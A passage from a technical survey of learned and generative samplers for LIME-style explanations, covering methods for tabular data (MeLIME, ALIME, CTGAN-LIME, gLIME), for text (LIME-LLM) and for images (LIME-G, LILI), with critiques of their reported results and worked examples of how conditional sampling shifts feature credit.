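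For tables with many features, MeLIME can apply PCA first, sample in the reduced space and convert the samples back. This generator uses one set of directions for the whole dataset, whereas LEAP fits a new flat patch around every instance. If the data lie on a curved surface, MeLIME's directions may be wrong near the applicant. GMM-LIME, which Knab and colleagues list, models the data as a mixture of normal distributions.

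Like ABELE, a third MeLIME generator uses an autoencoder, in this case a variational one. It encodes x into a few numbers, called the latent representation of x, adds a random amount between −r and r to each, and decodes the result.

Botari and colleagues demonstrate the kernel density generator on a spiral. The black box, a neural network, receives a point's two coordinates and predicts the length of the spiral up to that point. At the point (0, 8), the spiral runs almost horizontally, so the length depends mainly on the horizontal coordinate. MeLIME correctly gave that coordinate more importance, but LIME gave more to the vertical one.

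Botari and colleagues attribute LIME's result to samples away from the spiral, where the network's predictions are meaningless. These samples probably extend into the gap between (0, 8) and the spiral's next turn inward. If the spiral starts at the center, that turn crosses the vertical axis at about 1.6, where the length is only 2, compared with 32 at (0, 8). If the network interpolates across the gap, its prediction changes by about 5 per unit of height on average, but by only 1 per unit horizontally near (0, 8). LIME's result then likely reflects how the network connects the two turns, across a region where it has no data.

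They also explained a random forest's prediction for one iris flower. The surrogate's output differed from the forest's by about 0.12 with LIME and by at most 0.04 with MeLIME. Each comparison covers a single instance, so neither measures the method's average performance.

MeLIME also determines how many samples to draw, by adding them in batches and refitting the surrogate until the fit is good enough and the coefficients barely change from one batch to the next. The coefficient test gets easier to pass as sampling continues, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. After fifty equal batches, the latest is only 2 percent of the total, so the coefficients will hardly change even if they are still inaccurate. A separate run with new samples would test their stability better.

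### ALIME: an autoencoder that only measures distance

ALIME also trains an autoencoder, but uses it only to determine which samples count as close to x. The samples themselves come from a normal distribution. Knab and colleagues write that ALIME "samples from a Gaussian distribution with a trained autoencoder", which readers can easily take to mean that the autoencoder generates the samples.

Shankaranarayana and Runje describe the following steps.

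1. Standardize the training data, add a little noise to each record and train an autoencoder to recover the original. This makes it a denoising autoencoder.
2. Draw a large pool of points from a normal distribution, once for all future explanations.
3. Encode x and every point in the pool, then measure the distances between their latent representations.
4. Keep the n points closest to x, weight each by exp(−distance) and fit a ridge regression to the black box's predictions for them.

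The pseudocode selects the closest points from the training set instead of the pool. This must be a misprint, since the paper argues against fitting the surrogate on training data. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022) reimplemented the method in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* because its code was not public. They likewise drew the points from a normal distribution, 10,000 for each dataset, and used the autoencoder for the weights.

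#### Distance in latent space

Measuring distance in latent space has two advantages. If a table has ten near-copies of income and one column for debt, ordinary distance counts income ten times, while an autoencoder can store it once. Latent distance can also follow curved data. On the spiral, the point (0, 1.6) on the inner turn is only 6 units from (0, 8) in a straight line but 30 along the curve. The point (−9.4, 0) is 12 units from (0, 8) in a straight line and 14 along the curve. An autoencoder that has learned the spiral would rank (−9.4, 0) as closer to (0, 8), which is right for this black box.

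But we can't tell from latent distance whether a sample is realistic. Suppose the autoencoder compresses age and experience into a single number. If their correlation is again 0.9 and their standard deviations are again 12 years, the best linear compression keeps the sum of the two standardized values. The table compares three samples with an applicant who is 42 and has 20 years of experience.

| Sample | Input distance | Latent distance | ALIME's weight |
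|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 54, 32 years of work | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| Aged 42, 32 years of work | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Aged 30, 32 years of work | 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 |

The only realistic sample gets the lowest weight. The third person would have started work before she was born, yet she gets full weight because her low age cancels her long experience. A neural network may treat such points differently, but denoising encourages the same behavior, since it trains the autoencoder to map a corrupted record back to a plausible one. Decoding her record would expose the problem, because it would produce a 42-year-old with 20 years of work. ALIME doesn't use this reconstruction error, but a user could add it as a filter.

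The scale of the latent space is also arbitrary. If all latent values were multiplied by ten, then divided by ten before decoding, the reconstructions would not change, but a weight of 0.37 would fall to 0.00005. ALIME has no separate kernel width to compensate, so the scale that training happens to produce partly determines how local the explanation is.

#### What the tests found

Shankaranarayana and Runje compared ALIME with LIME on three medical datasets, using a small neural network as the black box. ALIME had a higher R², a smaller error on the instance being explained, and more stable coefficients over ten runs. The errors on the instance are directly comparable, but the R² values are not, because they come from different neighborhoods.

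Ranjbar and Safabakhsh measured how often the surrogate predicts the same class for x as the black box. On the liver data, their version of ALIME first reached its best agreement, 95 percent, with 1,900 of the 10,000 points. Agreement generally rose with the number of points on all three medical datasets, even though using more points widens the neighborhood, which might be expected to make a linear surrogate worse. Either the networks were fairly linear over a wide region, or the smaller neighborhoods had too few points for a reliable fit. On the Adult census data, agreement was only 79 percent with 1,000 points, so the surrogate and the network predicted different classes for about a fifth of the people being explained.

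### Generators that invent whole records

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces new records by training two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator learns to tell generated records from real ones. CTGAN is a GAN for tables with both numerical and categorical features. Its generator also accepts a list of requested categories, such as "rents her home".

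#### CTGAN-LIME

Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, train one CTGAN on the whole dataset. To explain a prediction for an applicant, they generate records conditioned on her categories and discard those that the discriminator scores below a threshold. They then label the remaining records with the black box and fit a linear surrogate to them.

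CTGAN-LIME is intended to expose models that detect an explainer's unrealistic queries and respond to them differently, and it generally did so better than LIME. Results on ordinary explanation quality were mixed. Saito and colleagues measured precision, which is the share of samples matching x on the explanation's selected features that also receive the same prediction as x. CTGAN-LIME scored 73.3 percent on COMPAS and 77.9 percent on German credit, compared with 71.5 and 74.6 percent for LIME. On data about crime in American communities, LIME scored higher, with 82.9 percent to CTGAN-LIME's 80.6.

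The applicant's income and debt play no part in generating the samples, so two renters with incomes of 1,000 and 10,000 euros get samples from the same distribution if their other categories match. The stated objective includes a limit on the distance from x, but no step in the procedure enforces it. According to Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's description, the communities data has no categorical features, so nothing ties the samples to the instance.

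Requesting the applicant's categories creates the opposite problem for those features. If the generator always produced the requested categories, every sample would be a renter, and the surrogate couldn't estimate the effect of owning a home. Saito and colleagues describe the request as an influence on the output, so some samples may have other categories, but the coefficient then depends on how often that happens.

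#### Linear model trees

Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, make the generator local by training a new CTGAN for every instance. They train it only on the nearest training records, 20 in their tests, and then use it to generate 500 samples, which the black box labels.

Their surrogate is a decision tree with a linear or logistic regression in each leaf. An applicant receives the path to her leaf and the coefficients that apply there. For a random forest trained on 10,000 LendingClub loans, one path required more than 3.5 recently opened accounts and a credit utilization of at most 81.4 percent. Above 81.4 percent, different features mattered most. The tree therefore shows the applicant where her coefficients stop applying, which a single linear surrogate does not.

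To compare the samplers, Lahiri and Edakunni trained each method's surrogate on its own samples, then tested it on those samples and on the other method's. The table shows how often the surrogate and a random forest predicted the same class.

| Dataset | Tree, CTGAN samples | Tree, LIME samples | LIME, LIME samples | LIME, CTGAN samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
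| Breast cancer | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Banknotes | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

LIME's surrogate degrades less when tested on the CTGAN samples, and it improves on the banknote data. Lahiri and Edakunni conclude that CTGAN represents the locality better and with less noise. But the same pattern would appear if the CTGAN samples were simply closer together. LIME's surrogate would then have been trained on a wide region that contains them, while the tree, trained on a small region, would have to extrapolate to LIME's samples.

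On three regression datasets, neither surrogate matched the forest well on the other method's samples. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the forest's predictions, so always predicting the mean would give an error of 1. The tree's error ranged from 1.2 to 14.3 on LIME's samples, and the error of LIME's surrogate ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 on CTGAN's.

The tree also accounts for most of the high fidelity in the table's first column. When Lahiri and Edakunni trained and tested it on LIME's samples instead, it scored 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, so replacing the sampler hardly changed the result. In a separate test, they used shallow decision trees as black boxes and checked how many of the truly relevant features each method ranked in its top half. Their method found 75 percent on breast cancer and 82 percent on heart disease, slightly more than LIME's 72 and 81. On the Pima data, it found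 82 percent, compared with LIME's 98.

A GAN trained on 20 records probably can't learn much about how a dozen features depend on each other. It may produce slightly altered copies of the 20 records, which a kernel density estimate could do with far less computation.

#### Three generators inside LIME

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replace LIME's sampler with one of three generators and call the result gLIME. (It is unrelated to Tan and colleagues' GLIME.)

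The first is a variational autoencoder that produces variations on x by encoding it once and decoding it many times, randomly switching off parts of the decoder each time. The second trains a network whose hidden units are normal distributions and draws records from those distributions. The third, TreeEnsemble, follows a path through a random tree and sets the features tested along the way. If the path requires an age under 30 and less than eight years of work, the new record satisfies both conditions. At the leaf, it draws the remaining features independently from the real records there, assuming that the path has captured the dependencies.

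They too wanted to expose models that recognize an explainer's queries. The last two generators made LIME much harder to deceive on two of three datasets, while the autoencoder made it easier to deceive. For ordinary black boxes, gLIME's explanations differed considerably from LIME's, but this doesn't show which were better.

In gLIME, the normal-distribution network and TreeEnsemble generate the same kind of records for every applicant and rely on LIME's kernel to make the explanation local. In an earlier calculation with ten independent features, weighting by the default kernel moved the center of the samples only 15 percent of the way toward the applicant. But if all ten features have a correlation of 0.9 and the generator reproduces it perfectly, the weighted center moves 62 percent of the way toward an applicant whose features are all above average, or all below, by the same amount.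 The spread along that direction shrinks to 62 percent of its original size. Correlated records differ much more in their distance from the applicant, so the kernel weights them more unevenly. The neighborhood is still wide, and if the features are nearly independent, even a perfect generator brings no improvement.

### What learned samplers miss, and what they cost

The applicants who most need an explanation may be the ones for whom these samplers have the least data. If no training record lies within r of an unusual applicant, MeLIME's kernel density generator has no records to sample from. A larger r solves that, but the samples then describe people unlike her. LEAP and the linear model trees always find their quota of neighbors, however distant, so the user gets no warning when the neighborhood isn't local.

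A generator trained on the whole dataset can also miss rare groups. Suppose 50 of the bank's 10,000 customers are farmers whose income depends on the harvest. A perfect generator would produce about 25 farmers in 5,000 samples, but GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which they produce only some of the kinds of records in the data. CTGAN's design is meant to reduce this problem, but pruning can bring it back, because a discriminator trained on few farmers may reject realistic ones. LIME's default sampler draws every category at its recorded frequency, so it still includes farmers but gives them implausible incomes.

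Exact relationships between columns are also hard to learn. Some columns in the communities data are population shares that must add up to 1, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think this is why better generators did not help on that dataset. They attribute the autoencoder's failures to poorly chosen settings.

All these methods replace LIME's kernel width with other settings or add to it.

| Method | How x affects the samples | When the sampler learns | Main settings |
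|---|---|---|---|
| DLIME | selects a cluster | once | number of clusters |
| LEAP | selects nearby records | for every instance | number of neighbors |
| MeLIME, kernel density | selects records within r | once | radius, bandwidth |
| MeLIME, autoencoder | starting point in latent space | once | radius, network |
| ALIME | selects and weights pool points | once | network, number of points |
| CTGAN-LIME | supplies its categories | once | network, pruning threshold |
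| Linear model trees | selects nearby records | for every instance | number of neighbors, network, tree depth |
| gLIME with TreeEnsemble | only through the kernel | once | kernel width, forest |

A bank that explains thousands of decisions can reasonably train a sampler once, but training a GAN for every applicant is much less practical. Lahiri and Edakunni also found that their trees were slow to train with many features, and had no principled way to choose the number of neighbors or training rounds. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend trying several generators and call for faster ones that are easier to configure.

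The radius in MeLIME's autoencoder is harder to interpret than a kernel width. A kernel width of one standard deviation corresponds to a definite number of euros for income and for debt. To interpret a latent radius of 0.5, someone has to decode a few hundred samples and look at how far their incomes and debts spread. A bank that uses such a sampler could report those ranges with the explanation. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends that users state how they defined the neighborhood, report the surrogate's fit and check its stability across random seeds. It describes local surrogates as most reliable when the perturbations stay near the data and the black box is close to linear there.

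HF-LIME, a recent method from *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, still samples from a ball around the instance instead of using a learned sampler. Its low error is not evidence that those samples are realistic, because an unrealistic neighborhood can be just as easy to fit.

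## Realistic perturbations for text and images

For text and images, most of each sample comes from the instance, so a generator only has to fill the gaps left by the mask, whereas a generator for tables has to produce whole records. LIME deletes masked words and covers masked image regions with a flat color, which puts many samples outside the data distribution. A language model can instead replace the masked words with plausible ones, and an inpainting model, which is trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, can do the same for image regions.

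### Words that BERT can guess

Input marginalization, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces one word of a text with likely alternatives from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. It queries the black box with each version of the text and averages the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities. The word's importance is the difference between the original output and this average.

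Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that this method assigns almost no importance to words BERT can predict with high confidence, however the classifier uses them. In a film review containing the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. The original sentence therefore makes up 98 percent of the average, and replacing the word can change the average output by at most 0.021. When Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights three times, the importance of such words stayed near zero. Across three datasets, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49 to 65 percent of the time.

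Replacing a single word instead of deleting it may also be largely unnecessary, since deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points on LIME's samples, which lose about half their words. Pham and colleagues therefore tried BERT inside LIME, using its top guesses to fill all the gaps in each sample.

The results were mixed. One test deletes the top-ranked words from the training texts and retrains the classifier. Accuracy fell slightly more with the BERT version's rankings than with LIME's, which favors the BERT version. But retraining measures how much the words reveal about the correct label, not how the original classifier used them. The BERT version agreed slightly less than LIME with the words people had marked as important, with an F1 score of 0.557 compared with 0.568.

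The fill-in can also restore the original word while the mask still marks it as missing. If BERT restores a word in nine out of ten samples that mask it, a word with a true effect of 0.40 gets a coefficient of about 0.04. It ranks below a word with an effect of 0.10 that BERT never restores. A user can compare the texts and correct the mask, but the word is still almost never missing from the samples.

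Pham and colleagues also showed that a test can favor methods that remove words the same way the test does. Plain deletion beat input marginalization when the test deleted important words, but lost when the test replaced them using BERT.

### Generating whole sentences

*Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2022) presents X-SPELLS, which generates complete sentences. Much like ABELE for images, it encodes a short text with a variational autoencoder, generates random neighbors in the latent space and decodes them into sentences for the black box to label. A decision tree fitted to the neighbors helps choose which examples to show the user, some with the same label as the original and some with another. Lampridis and colleagues report higher fidelity than LIME on three datasets and comparable stability.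 The user sees how the black box labels similar sentences but gets no coefficient for each word.

*LLiMe*, by Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), generates its neighborhood with a large language model. Mihaila and colleagues object that its free paraphrases change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so a linear surrogate cannot separate their effects on the prediction. Their method, LIME-LLM, limits what the language model may change.

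### How LIME-LLM rewrites a sentence

LIME-LLM keeps LIME's masks and linear surrogate but replaces deletion with rewriting.

1. Choose a mask that differs from all the others.
2. Instruct the language model to copy every word marked 1 exactly and write something new for every word marked 0.
3. Query the black box with the rewritten sentence and pair its output with the mask.
4. After 20 sentences, fit a weighted linear model to the masks and outputs.

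Each mask produces exactly one sentence. The surrogate never sees the new words, only which of the original ones are gone.

The language model has instructions to preserve the classifier's predicted label in half of the 20 sentences (neutral infill) and to push the prediction toward another label in the rest (boundary infill). Boundary masks are more likely to hide words already thought to be important, and the instructions rule out synonyms for those words because the model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor".

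LIME-LLM weights each sentence by the average of two cosine similarities to the original, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, also weights altered prompts by semantic distance, but uses a kernel with an adjustable width, which LIME-LLM lacks. In a sentence of 20 different words, replacing five lowers the word similarity to 0.75 and replacing ten lowers it to 0.50. The weights therefore vary fairly little, and the masks and the language model largely determine how local the explanation is.

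#### One sentence, four rewrites

Suppose a classifier gives "The service was terrible" a 0.98 probability of being negative.

| Change | Resulting text | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "terrible" | The service was | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Neutral infill for "terrible" | The service was poor | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Boundary infill for "terrible" | The service was great | 0.02 | 0.96 |
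| Boundary infill for "was" | The service wasn't terrible | 0.30 | 0.68 |

"Poor" restores most of the evidence the mask was supposed to remove. "Great" removes negative evidence and adds positive evidence, so the drop of 0.96 combines two effects. In the last row, the language model follows the instruction to change the label by adding a negation, and the surrogate attributes the effect of "wasn't" to "was".

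The coefficient of "terrible" also depends on the mix of instructions. If half the sentences that replace it use boundary infill, the average drop is about 0.50, and if three quarters do, it is 0.73. Boundary masks favor words already thought to be important, which partly explains why those words get larger coefficients.

Holding the other words fixed doesn't fully isolate one feature, because a mask usually hides several words. The regression has to separate their effects, and 20 samples are few for that. A 20-word sentence needs 21 coefficients including the intercept, so the data alone cannot determine them and the estimates also depend on the penalty. Generating several rewrites per mask would at least show how much the output depends on the language model's choice of words.

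### LIME-LLM's scores

Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers' predictions for 50 sentences from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts), and CoLA (sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or not). The classifiers had labeled all the selected sentences correctly, and the selected CoLA sentences were all unacceptable.

The main score is AUC, which here is the probability that an explanation ranks a word that people marked as important above one they did not. The comparison covers LIME, LLiMe, Partition SHAP, and Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals.

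| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three datasets, but LIME's scores look wrong. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal on CoLA, but a ranking with no signal would score 0.5, and LIME scores 0.255. Reversing LIME's ranking would raise its score to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, higher than LIME-LLM on both.

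A likely cause is that LIME explained the wrong class. Its library explains class 1 unless the user chooses another, and in CoLA, class 1 means "acceptable". This default would reverse the coefficients for every CoLA sentence in the test. It would also reverse them for the half of the SST-2 reviews that are negative, which fits LIME's score of almost exactly 0.5 there. Rerunning LIME for the predicted class would show whether this is the cause. Until then, the reported improvements of 34 to 135 percent over LIME are unreliable.

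The kernel width may also have put LIME at a disadvantage. Mihaila and colleagues give the default as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. With a width of 0.75, a 20-word sentence missing one word would get a weight of about 0.003, and one missing two words would get almost none.

LIME-LLM's lead over the other methods is smaller. On SST-2, it beats Integrated Gradients by 0.016 on only 50 sentences, and it has a lower area under the precision-recall curve (0.425 versus 0.483). LLiMe failed to produce valid explanations for 86 percent of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

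#### Whose idea of importance

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language model used in the main tests, has learned which words make a review negative. If what it learned influences the masks and rewrites, the explanation can match human judgment even when the classifier relies on something else.

To prepare development data, Mihaila and colleagues had an older Claude model mark the words that justify a label, without querying the classifier. It reached F1 scores of 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.88 on CoLA. A useful baseline would therefore ask the language model directly for the important words. A better test would use a classifier known to rely on an irrelevant word.

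The reference labels may also favor LIME-LLM. According to the main text, two people labeled the test sentences independently, but according to an appendix, they verified labels generated by a language model. If the appendix is accurate, the SST-2 and CoLA scores partly measure agreement between language models.

Changing the language model changes the scores considerably. With GPT-4.1, the SST-2 score fell from 0.681 to 0.578, although the classifier stayed the same. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as Claude on SST-2, better on HateXplain and worse on CoLA. Contrary to the paper's claim, the combined similarity measure was not consistently best. Shared words alone did better on CoLA, and embeddings alone did better on SST-2.

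LIME-LLM requests all 20 rewrites in a single prompt and took about 23 seconds per explanation with Claude. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls for the 150 sentences and took more than four minutes per explanation.

Boundary infill also depends on whether the language model can change the classifier's prediction. McAleese and Keane (2024) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* that rewrites by large language models read naturally but often left a BERT classifier's output unchanged. Such failures don't invalidate the surrogate, because it is fitted to the classifier's actual outputs, but they leave less variation in those outputs to fit.

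Mihaila and colleagues have not tested long documents, where 20 masks could cover only a tiny share of the possible changes. Other recent work changes the units or the size of the neighborhood. *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Nisticò, 2025) uses learned semantic features and groups of words to generate neighbors. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a proxy to narrow the neighborhood for long inputs.

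### Choosing a fill for an image

An image explanation depends just as much on the fill, the content that replaces a masked region. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) replaces the usual flat colors and blurring with adversarially generated samples. A region may then score highly because it is easy to attack rather than because it was important to the original prediction.

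In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills, including black and several kinds of average color, on a photograph of a band-aid. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important patch with any of them. A fill close to the original color changes the image little, and the outline of a flat patch can still show what was there.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) measured how much evidence different fills leave behind. They covered the birds in 1,000 photographs and checked how often the classifier Inception-v3 still identified them correctly. The classifier identified 26 percent of the birds after blurring, 13 percent after gray fill, 9 percent after inpainting and 4 percent after random noise. Noise removed the most evidence but looked the least realistic.

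Their method, LIME-G, fills the gaps with DeepFill, an inpainting model, and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. In one photograph, graying out the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. Across 200 images, about a fifth of LIME's samples fell into three classes, much as in Jain and colleagues' tests. The predictions for LIME-G's samples were spread much more evenly.

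LIME-G's explanations were modestly better than LIME's on two measures. The error in locating the main object fell from 28.1 to 26.6 percent, and removing the top-ranked pixels lowered the classifier's confidence faster. The two methods were about equal on a third measure, the saliency score explained below.

DeepFill works best when it can extend a background over a missing object. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed the background and kept a bird, DeepFill filled the gap with feathers and beaks. LIME's random masks can also leave an object visible while hiding much of its surroundings, so LIME-G can add evidence for the class it is explaining.

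### LILI and its expanded masks

LILI, the method in *Inpainting Insights*, replaces DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainting model that uses information from across the whole image to fill large gaps. LaMa fills gaps so well that it can restore the object the mask was meant to remove, because LIME's superpixels rarely follow an object's edge exactly and LaMa can work from the sliver left outside the mask. In one photograph, LaMa painted back three rose hips that the mask had covered.

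LILI therefore expands each removed superpixel by m pixels around its outline. It computes the expanded shapes once per image, then forms each sample's mask from the union of the shapes for the superpixels removed in that sample. With an expansion of eight pixels, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

Expanding the mask also removes parts of neighboring superpixels that the surrogate's input still marks as present. Suppose an image is a grid of squares 42 pixels wide, and the mask removes half of them at random. Expanding the mask by eight pixels leaves about 64 percent of each retained square visible on average, while expanding it by three leaves 86 percent. A patch's coefficient then includes some of the effect of damaging its neighbors.

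#### Realism, explanation quality and time

Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the internal features that an Inception network computes for two sets of images:

FID = ‖μ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ + Σ_g − 2(ΣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and μ_g and Σ_g are those of the generated images' features. With a single feature, the score is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

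The saliency score is computed for the best crop around the top-ranked patches. It is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image (counted as 0.05 if smaller) minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right class on the enlarged crop. Lower scores are better, so a small crop that the classifier still confidently assigns to the right class scores well.

| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
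|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency, no expansion (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Saliency, 3 pixels | – | −1.699 | −1.816 |
| Saliency, 8 pixels | – | −1.744 | −1.692 |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

LILI's FID is far lower than the others, but the metric here compares the perturbed images with the same 10,000 photographs they were made from. A model that perfectly restored every missing patch would score 0 yet be useless for explanations. The reconstructed rose hips would improve LaMa's score, so FID has to be read alongside a measure of how much evidence the fill removes.

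LILI's best saliency score is 0.19 lower than LIME's, which is equivalent to a crop about 17 percent smaller with the same probability. The test used only 100 images, and Lindl and colleagues chose the best expansion on those same images. With an expansion of eight pixels, LIME-G did better than LILI.

Lindl and colleagues found LIME most stable when they compared rankings of the top ten superpixels over ten runs. This contradicts the earlier study by Agarwal and Nguyen, who compared whole heatmaps over five runs and found LIME-G more stable than LIME. The studies also used different classifiers and sample sizes, so the effect of inpainting on stability remains unclear. Lindl and colleagues suspect that inpainting adds variation because the fill for one patch depends on which other patches are missing.

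#### A cup split in two

Suppose a cup covers two superpixels, its left and right halves, and the classifier gives "cup" a probability of 0.90. The table assumes both halves matter equally. The last column gives each half's coefficient when the surrogate is fitted to all four possible masks with equal weights.

| Fill | Probability, one half removed | Probability, both removed | Drop from removing one half | Coefficient |
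|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Inpainting | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Inpainting with expanded mask | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

If only one half of the cup is missing, the inpainting model completes the cup from the other half. If both halves are missing, it fills in an empty table. Gray fill leaves a cup-shaped outline even when both halves are missing.

Inpainting, the better fill, makes the explanation more sensitive to neighborhood size. A very narrow neighborhood contains mostly images with one missing patch, so each half gets a coefficient near 0.02. With all four masks weighted equally, the coefficient is 0.44. Lindl and colleagues mention the same behavior as a possible advantage, because the samples can show that an object disappears only when all its parts do. However, a linear surrogate cannot represent that interaction, so it divides the effect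 between the two halves.

### Replacing whole objects with diffusion

Diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, can produce more convincing fills than LaMa but take much longer. Lindl and colleagues contrast the computation LILI needs with that of a method from *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The latter method outlines seals in drone photographs with a segmentation model, repaints the outlined areas with Stable Diffusion, and runs the seal detector again. It needs few samples because it tests specific edits without fitting a surrogate.

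Stable Diffusion takes about 8.6 seconds per image on one graphics processor, according to figures cited by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues. At that rate, the 1,000 samples for a default LIME explanation would take about 2.4 hours, compared with 12 seconds for LILI on different hardware.

Replacing seals with ice or water eliminated all detections in 36 of 44 photographs. The paper gives a mean confidence of 0.108 for the other eight, but that figure is consistent with an average over all 44, counting the 36 as zero. In that case, the remaining detections would average about 0.59, not far below the original 0.70. In some photographs, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another.

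Replacing seals with boats was harder. Stable Diffusion painted a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector still detected a seal in half of those. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. But Stable Diffusion had to paint each boat inside a seal-shaped mask, so the detector may have been responding to a seal outline that the edit preserved. Repeating the edit with a rectangular mask would help distinguish between the two explanations.

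## What data-like sampling does to the meaning of an explanation

Realistic perturbations keep the black box's inputs similar to its training data, but they also change what a coefficient means. With conditional sampling, a feature that the black box never uses can get nearly half the credit for a prediction.

### Four masks, two answers

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income, x₁, and years of work, x₂, both measured in standard deviations from their means. Its model scores applicants by income alone, so f(x) = x₁. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the applicant whose score is being explained is one standard deviation above average on both.

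With two features, there are four possible masks. The bank can replace a masked feature with its mean, which is 0, or with values drawn from its distribution given the unmasked feature. Among customers with x₂ = 1, income averages 0.9.

| Mask | Features kept | Output, mean fill | Average output, conditional fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | income | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | years of work | 0 | 0.9 |
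| (0, 0) | neither | 0 | 0 |

If all four masks have equal weight, a feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature kept minus the average output with it replaced. Filling with the mean gives

x₁: (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1

x₂: (1 + 0)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0

and conditional filling gives

x₁: (1 + 1)/2 − (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.55

x₂: (1 + 0.9)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.45

The coefficient of 0.45 measures how much information years of work provides about the model's output. It is the average of 0.9, when income is unknown, and 0, when income is known and years of work adds nothing. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a similar example with two binary features that always match, in which the unused feature gets exactly half the credit.

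With conditional sampling, adding a column to the table can change the explanation of a model that ignores that column. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this with health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional sampling assigned it importance and reduced the importance of the other features.

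The conditional result also depends on the kernel. If the kernel is so narrow that the mask (0, 0) gets almost no weight, the coefficients become 0.1 and 0. Replacing income alone barely changes the output, because years of work nearly determine the replacement value.

### The fit matters as much as the sampler

Conditional filling causes this split because the surrogate's inputs are masks. If the bank instead drew complete customer records from the correlated data and fitted the surrogate to their actual incomes and years of work, ordinary linear regression would return coefficients of 1 and 0, because these reproduce every output exactly.

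A ridge penalty brings the split back. With a penalty of 0.1 per sample, the surrogate minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.1(β₁² + β₂²), so its coefficients satisfy

1.1β₁ + 0.9β₂ = 1

0.9β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 0.9

The solution is β₁ = 0.725 and β₂ = 0.225. Income and years of work usually rise together in the samples, so the data determine the sum of the coefficients much better than their difference. The penalty therefore lowers the sum only from 1 to 0.95, but lowers the difference from 1 to 0.5.

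With 5,000 equally weighted samples, LIME's default penalty changes each coefficient by only about 0.001. A narrow kernel that reduces the total weight to ten raises the penalty to 0.1 per unit of weight, and the smaller spread of the samples strengthens the penalty's effect further.

Binning has a similar effect even without a penalty. Suppose the bank replaces LIME's sampler with a perfect generator of correlated customers but keeps the default bins. The surrogate's inputs then show only whether each feature is in the top quarter, so the years-of-work bin helps predict where income falls within the income bin. With equal weights, the coefficients are about 1.2 for income and 0.7 for years of work, so years of work gets roughly a third of the credit even though the bank's model doesn't use it.

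| Samples | Surrogate's inputs | Ridge penalty per sample | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
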